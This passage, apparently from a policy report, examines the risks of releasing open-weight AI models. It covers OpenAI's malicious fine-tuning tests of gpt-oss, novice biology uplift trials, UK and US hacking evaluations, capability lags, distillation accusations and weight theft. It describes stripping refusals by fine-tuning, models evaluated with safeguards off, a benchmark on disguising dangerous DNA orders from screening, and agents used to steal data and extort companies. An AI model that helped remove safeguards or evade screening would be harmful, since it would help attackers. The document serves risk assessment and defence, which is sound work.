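| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

OpenAI's first conclusion from these results was that gpt-oss did not reach a "High" level of capability in either subject. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a High level in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, and fine-tuned gpt-oss was mostly no better than o3. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed with the conclusion.

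On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues also concluded that the release might add a little to biological risk without significantly advancing what was possible. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model. In the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they wrote that they believed the "net new harm" was limited.

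The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious, because OpenAI did not apply malicious fine-tuning to the rival models. Their scores probably understate what an attacker could get from them, so the real gap was probably smaller than the table shows.

Other choices may have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were fairly small, and the model worked with simple tools. The team also did not try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. No outsider had access to an o3 without refusals, so using that version to stand in for a jailbroken o3 probably overstated what attackers could already do with closed models.

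OpenAI asked outside experts to check the method. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six urgent ones, but remained concerned that OpenAI had not published the scores that would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. This weakens the first conclusion, because outsiders cannot check how far below the High threshold gpt-oss was. METR's nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

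The study's hacking results are its most dated. Training gpt-oss on hacking hardly improved its performance, mainly because its failures weren't specific to hacking. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. That may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but so many failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

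Models have since become much better at long tasks, so those general failures offer less protection. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published about 15 months after gpt-oss, solved most of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test. The tests differ, but we can infer little from a reassuring result for gpt-oss in 2025 about what a release in late 2026 adds.

### What novices can do with AI on a computer

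All the scores in OpenAI's study belong to models working alone, whereas uplift trials measure what people gain from using one.

Early studies with human participants produced mostly weak results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates the human studies since 2023, beginning with a classroom exercise that had no proper comparison group. In a 2024 randomised exercise, 15 small teams worked on biological attacks, and those with a language model did not do significantly better than those with only the web. A later controlled trial found larger effects. Participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4, but the table lists no significance test for either ratio.

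The clearest effect appears in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of 57 people with little knowledge of biology. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy and answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most completed one long computing task.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 95% interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data, ran from 2.63 to 6.87, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But novices with AI often did worse than the models did alone, which suggests that they weren't using the models' full capabilities.

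These tasks covered reading, reasoning and design. No one had to keep cells alive or notice that a sample looked wrong.

### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI would help novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 153 people in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

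The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. After four hours of training in using AI, everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. Participants first practised with a pipette, then had to grow human cells, assemble two pieces of DNA and produce the virus. A fifth task was to measure RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and included useless items in the list of available materials.

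The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the 95% interval is very wide. AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

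After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is compatible with no benefit, but it makes a fivefold improvement very unlikely for these models and users.

The trial turned out to be too small to settle whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the success rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not show that AI gave no help.

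It is also hard to say whether the laboratory work was easier or harder than a real attempt. A real attacker would have to buy equipment, obtain materials without arousing suspicion and join the separate steps into one process. But a determined attacker might take longer than eight weeks, use AI more skilfully or hire someone with experience.

### Why written tests and laboratory results differ

METR (2026) points out that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It seems odd, then, that novices using similar models did so poorly.

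One reason is that experts write most of these test questions. A test question already contains the relevant details in the right technical language, whereas a novice with a dish of dying cells may not know which details matter. Novices are also less likely to recognise a wrong answer or think of a useful follow-up question. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People can learn some tacit knowledge by watching someone do the work, which may explain YouTube's higher rating.

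Poor advice from the models was another reason. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to pick the right DNA fragments from a set of 17, a problem they could solve entirely on a computer.

The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. The 12 people who made the correct DNA are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56, so failure at the laboratory work was less common than the original analysis suggested.

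The 41% figure may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the reanalysis shows that some failures came from a problem that better models could solve, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The biosecurity review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also cites evidence that recent models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Novices need more than accurate guidance, but the 2025 models often failed to give even that. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger effect.

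A large effect in the laboratory would not increase risk by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. A doubling would still be very serious, but the smaller increase is consistent with laboratory skill being one of several things an attacker needs.

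### A trial against an existing open-weight model

The Active Site trial compared AI with the internet, so it provides little evidence of what one more release would add. Reflection AI, an American developer, tried to measure that before publishing its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, which anyone could already download.

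Twenty people completed the trial, ten with each model, although Reflection AI does not report assigning them at random. None had a scientific education or had studied beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only their assigned model. An expert then scored each plan against 14 requirements and on how far it got through the necessary stages.

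The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the two groups would look much the same.

The trial cannot support Reflection AI's broad conclusion that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". It had no group working without AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped. It was also so small that it could easily have missed an effect in one user out of 20. The median score was zero in both groups, but an attack needs only one capable user, so the score of 56 is the most interesting result. Nobody tested whether the plan that scored 56 would work in a laboratory.

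The trial is consistent with Reflection AI's other evidence that Beam adds little to what was already available. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam came first among 13 open-weight models with 61%, but four others scored 60% or more. On a test of designing DNA fragments, it came eleventh. It also refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, more than any of the others except Meta's Muse Glimmer, though refusals offer less protection once users can fine-tune the model. Reflection AI is now in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

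### How small increases add up

All 13 models beat the human reference score of 31% on the pathogen test. Beam adds very little compared with the other models, but a lot compared with a time when no open-weight model could beat that score. Reflection AI's rating system uses the first comparison, rating a model's effect "Limited" if the model does not materially worsen the threat relative to comparable open-weight models.

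Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of releases can pass the same test while the total risk keeps rising. Reflection AI's comparison, for instance, included gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had published partly because it was close to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. In the invented example, the release added 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, or $10 million of harm a year, compared with other open-weight models. Fifteen such releases in a row, each from a different developer, would raise the chance from 2% to 5% and the yearly harm by $150 million.

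Wallace and colleagues warned of a limitation in their own method: a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach the High level, or the "Critical" level above it, without any of them making a clear jump. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

Supporters of the marginal approach can reply that a developer controls only its own decision. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a second one protects hardly anyone, however alarming the total risk may be, and denies everyone else its benefits.

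The argument that a release adds little to existing models is convincing when the new model is no better than the old ones and doesn't attract new attackers by being cheaper or easier to run. It is less convincing when the model is slightly better, because every developer in a series of small improvements can make the same argument. If open-weight developers include closed models in the baseline, each new closed model also helps to justify an open one after some capability lag. Moonshot defended Kimi K3.1 Pro this way.

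Another reply is that society can adapt. Better software security makes cyberattacks less likely to succeed, and better vaccines reduce the harm from biological attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* accepts that such measures could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. But models can learn to defeat some defences. Companies that make custom DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, and one of the tests in Reflection AI's report asked models to disguise such sequences. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%. The test covered only ten sequences and nobody placed an order, so it does not show that the disguised sequences would have passed a real supplier's checks.

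The main alternative is a limit on total risk that stays the same however many models others have released. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI uses "red lines" for outcomes it defines as unacceptable and "yellow lines" for early signs that a developer should add safeguards. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should act at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because they cannot add most safeguards to an open-weight model after releasing it.

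A fixed limit would stop the gradual climb, but someone has to decide where to set it, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices is enough to matter. OpenAI's High level works as a fixed limit, but METR's review shows that outsiders learn little from such a limit when the developer does not share the threshold scores.

Once any open-weight model has crossed a fixed limit, a developer who respects the limit must still withhold a later model that crosses it, even though that model may add almost nothing to what attackers can do with the first, which is still available. A fixed limit is therefore most useful for stopping the first model to reach it, and marginal risk is a better guide to the models that follow.

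Developers could make the gradual rise easier to see by testing each new model against an old baseline as well as the latest one. A trial like Reflection AI's would then need a third group that uses only the internet.

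## How long do open-weight models take to match closed ones?

In 2026 the best open-weight models have usually matched closed models that came out about four to seven months earlier. This lag varies with the test and with how researchers decide that two models match. In hacking, the lag shortened between 2025 and mid-2026 and has since held roughly steady, while open-weight models have become much more capable.

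### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure a capability lag by giving an open-weight model the same tests as a series of older closed models. They look for the closed model with a similar score and count the months between the two releases. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple subtraction:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − first date on which a closed model scored at least as high

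By this rule, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind on a general index, where it matched GPT-5.4. But it scored 51 when the closed model Claude Fable 5 already had 60. The lag measures how much earlier a closed model reached GLM-5.2's level. How long open-weight models will take to reach 60 depends on how fast they improve.

Few models match exactly, so the measured lag depends on what researchers count as a match. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, about 152 points on its general capability index. Among closed models, GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150 points, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, has about 153. The lag is therefore more than eight months if measured from GPT-5, but five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. The scores are also uncertain, with a plausible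 range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6.

Epoch AI therefore counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher. This daily measure includes the wait for the next open-weight model, which a comparison of release dates leaves out.

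### The British tests of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. The paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each of which may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, taking programs apart to see how they work, and breaking codes. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security knowledge, and the eight hardest required ten or more years of experience. The models had five attempts at each task.

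The second test used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model got ten runs, each of up to 100 million tokens. The Opus and Sonnet models in the table are closed models from Anthropic.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
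| Closest match on the short tasks | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Closest match on the network | Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full network run | $46, against $85 for Opus | $1.19, against $85 for Opus |
| Cost of a short task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

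AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the network, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the best at hacking, so its lag there was longer than seven months.

AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long task going.

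One network run with Opus costs about as much as 70 with V4-Pro. An attacker can try more than once, so the lower cost might make up for some of the difference in skill. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, though AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

The simulated networks had no active defenders or security software, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A good result therefore does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

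The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Other estimates are longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, measures the lag from the first AI system to reach a given level, even if only a laboratory or its partners could use it. By that measure, open-weight models took at most 10 months to reach a "capable" standard at finding and confirming software flaws, and at most 14 months to reach an "expert" one. *SoK* puts the lag on benchmarks at about 8 months.

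### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In a joint preliminary assessment, the British and American AI institutes found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They released the assessment four days before Moonshot published the model's weights in July 2026.

ExploitBench tested models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

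On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes saw the one success as evidence that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gave it access.

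The institutes tested the American models with the filters and other outside safeguards switched off. Customers get less help with hacking than the models gave in these tests, so the practical difference for an attacker was smaller than the difference in scores.

Less than five months later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests of Moonshot's improved model on three new networks with stronger security. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, represented the best closed models at the time, although Anthropic has since released better ones. Faisal (2026) gives the detailed results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

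| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: antivirus on every machine, attacker starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: attacker starts outside with no password | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none, but once reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy: no planted way in and no known weakness | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

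Each successful run of Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The model refused no requests, so the testers did not need a jailbreak, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It performed this well despite the data filtering that Constantin described.

The tests included so few attempts that they could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two models. Both models scored zero on Zero Energy, which is little evidence of which one is better. The tests did not cover writing exploits for software flaws, where Kimi K3 had been far behind in July, and they again had no active defenders.

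Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its developer released the weights about two weeks later. The lag to the weight release, which matters more for misuse, is about five months, still within AISI's July range.

The risk from open-weight models can rise sharply even if the lag stays the same. In spring 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Open-weight models make a similar jump about five months later if the lag holds. In June the best open-weight model got about a third of the way through an attack on a network with no security software. By November anyone could download one that sometimes completed an attack on a network with antivirus on every machine.

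OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models have since broken into Zero Energy in every run they completed. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to reach the capabilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

### Estimates outside cybersecurity

Most recent estimates of the lag in general ability are also below a year. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. An August 2025 analysis on the same list found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models within a year.

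The long-term trend is less clear. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI report that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The lag was four months in early 2026, but much of the apparent narrowing may come from a change of method. When Epoch AI later applied its general index to January 2023 through October 2025, it found an average lag of only three months, so on that index the lag has grown slightly. AISI's two estimates are better evidence of a real narrowing, at least in hacking.

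General indexes may also make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On a public mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97%, but both were so near full marks that the test could hardly show a difference. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so comparisons of public models miss them.

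The lag is harder to judge in biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other subjects. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it measured how often and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers were right.

In OpenAI's worst-case study, fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well on some biology tests as o3, a model less than four months older, and worse on others. This gives a rough idea of the lag, but it does not show how long a rival would need to catch up, because OpenAI made both models.

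### What a few months are worth

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model as good as the best closed one, and a rival would have published an equally good model five months later anyway. The early release gives anyone five extra months to use the capability without safeguards. The added harm depends on what defenders would have done with that time.

The numbers in this example are invented. A new closed model can exploit a flaw that 1,000 organisations have. Defenders hear about the flaw at once and start fixing it. Attackers who have the weights break into 100 vulnerable organisations a month until none are left.

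| Situation | Break-ins if the weights come out at once | Break-ins if they come out after 5 months | Prevented by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders fix 150 organisations a month | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Defenders fix 20 a month | 833 | 750 | 83 |
| Defenders cannot fix the flaw | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Defenders fix 150 a month, but attackers already have an equally good tool | 400 | 400 | 0 |

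In the first row, after an immediate release, 250 organisations a month are either fixed or broken into. This lasts four months, and attackers break into 400 organisations. With the delay, defenders fix 750 organisations before the release, and attackers break into only 100 of the remaining 250. Each month of delay prevents 60 break-ins when defenders are fast and about 17 when they are slow. In the third row, the delay only postpones the harm, which still has some value because a lasting fix may be found in the meantime.

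Anthropic tried to use the time this way in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. About five months after the project was announced, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models.

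That last step can create an opening for attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Developers keep publishing new fixes, so holding back a model for five months does not permanently remove this weakness. The delay would help if browser makers used it to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

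The lag between releases is also only a rough guide to how long a particular attacker has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes this lag from the time an attacker needs to get an adequate substitute by any route, and from the time defenders need to put protection in place. A state that can steal a closed model's weights may wait less than five months, while a small criminal group may need longer because it still has to rent chips and learn to use the model. Distillation, which may be one reason the lags are so short, gives well-resourced developers another way to get a substitute.

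## Would keeping weights closed contain the capability?

Keeping weights closed would probably confine a dangerous capability to a limited set of actors for months rather than years. Withholding the weights removes the easiest way to get them, but rivals can still build an equally good model, learn from published research, hire the developer's staff, train on the closed model's answers or steal the file. Criminals can also misuse the hosted service without having the weights.

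### Rivals, published methods and staff

A rival trying to match a closed model has an advantage over the original developer because it knows the result is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, and a description of its training method, which other developers could copy. US agencies now accuse DeepSeek of also training on American models' answers, so R1 may not have been an entirely independent discovery.

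Developers can slow this route by publishing less, as most of them now do, but they cannot stop their researchers from changing jobs. Researchers who leave take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. Trade-secret law forbids them to take files. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. The law does much less to stop engineers from using what they remember, and California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that ban staff from joining a competitor.

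### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper every year. Better model designs, data and training methods produce the same result with less computing, and better chips make each calculation cheaper.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the first effect from models developed between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If that rate continues:

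cost after *t* months = cost today × 0.5^(*t* ÷ halving time in months)

The table applies this to a training run that needs $100 million of computing today.

| Halving time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | $19 million | $3.6 million | $0.7 million |
| 8 months | $35 million | $12.5 million | $4.4 million |
| 14 months | $55 million | $30 million | $17 million |

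Cheaper chips would lower these figures further. If a dollar also bought 30% more computing each year, the middle estimate after three years would be about $2 million.

The estimate is based on how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities, and it leaves out the cost of salaries and failed experiments. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) also found that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs, so small developers may have benefited less. Still, many more organisations can spend $4 million than $100 million, and any one of them could publish its weights.

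### Chip controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls are the main obstacle to independent development there. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that they raise China's costs, delay its models and give the United States time to deploy its own. Anthropic argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because China makes few of its own and more computing power generally produces a better model.

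Chinese developers have nevertheless kept improving. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the controls limit their computing power, but they have compensated with more efficient algorithms. Moonshot still trained Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports a blind comparison in which developers preferred the website and app interfaces Kimi K3 built to those built by every leading American model.

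Smuggling and cloud computing both weaken the export controls on chips. The US Commerce Department does not treat renting out computing power as an export, according to CM Trade Law (2026), so a Chinese company may be able to rent chips it cannot buy. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate such rentals. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the policy institute IAPS argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

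Chip controls slow the training of a new model much more than the use of an existing one. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 needs only eight modern chips to run it. Like controls on centrifuge parts, chip controls can delay a capable country, but they have little effect on a small group that waits for someone else to publish the weights.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. A developer sends many requests to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a weaker "student" to produce similar ones. The student learns from finished solutions, so its developer avoids much of the expensive trial and error that went into the teacher.

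Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but American developers accuse some Chinese companies of secretly distilling American models, against the developers' terms of service. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, beginning with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The figures are given in exchanges, each of which is one request and its answer.

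| Accusation made in 2026 | Company accused | Period covered | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Not given | Over 16 million in total |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

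The two Alibaba figures overlap. The September figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In it, Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers, and keeping some of the exchanges for training.

The US government has backed the companies. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions, according to Quartz (2026). In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies of distillation in a joint advisory. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in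 *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

The main Chinese reply is that distillation is normal and that the Americans want to protect a monopoly. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who formerly led a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper. China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

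Large-scale secret distillation probably happened, since several American companies and agencies report it, but the details deserve some caution. Anthropic's counts come from its own records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out more than six months after R1, so they cannot have contributed to the original release of R1.

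The agencies also report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so its answers could have influenced only the last part of training.

It is harder to say how much distillation shortens the capability lag. Anthropic believes distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the best American models but not level with them. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It could also help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the exchanges were about those subjects, and the teacher's safeguards did not carry over. But training a large student model still takes chips and skilled engineers, so distillation mainly helps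 companies that are already strong.

Developers try to slow distillation by banning suspicious accounts and hiding most of a model's reasoning. The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. These measures have had limited success. Alibaba soon moved its requests to other accounts after Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 that it had linked to the company.

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, explains why bans achieve little. Students, programmers and hobbyists in China buy access to American models from unofficial resellers, often for 70% to 90% below the official price. Some resellers also sell their customers' saved conversations to AI developers. This business would exist without distillation, so measures aimed only at distillation won't end it. Uren thinks penalties on particular companies would deter more, but doubts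 that the US government will risk its relations with China. In June it held back from putting more than 100 Chinese companies on a trade blacklist.

A developer can also keep a model from the public. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. But Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and performed about as well in the British hacking tests. Distilling Fable 5 may still have helped Kimi, because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards.

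### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the whole model, without the filters and monitoring that surround it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
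| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and dishonest employees |
| SL4 | Most operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and paying outsiders to test the defences. It judged that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Strict security also slows research, which puts companies at a disadvantage in a race. When Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not aim to stop states that targeted the company specifically.

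The best-known leaks required no elaborate break-in. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta started sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. These cases show how hard it is to keep weights within a limited group once they are shared. They provide little evidence about theft by states, which have strong reasons to keep a successful theft secret.

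State theft also differs from open release, because a government that steals a model would probably not publish the weights. The model gives it an advantage over its rivals only while they lack it. The capability would therefore reach a powerful new actor, but not every criminal group.

### Misuse of a hosted model

An attacker who can get past a closed model's safeguards doesn't need its weights. Anthropic describes operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Members of a criminal network used Claude to steal data and extort companies. In one of their operations, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing data from about 200 customers of a single software company.

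These cases show that closed models already help serious attackers, though Anthropic chose the cases because they were unusual, and they involved older or less capable models than Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because Anthropic hosted the models itself, it could see the activity, ban the accounts and warn the authorities. But it often did so only after the attackers had done damage, and the attackers could move to another company's model or to an open-weight one.

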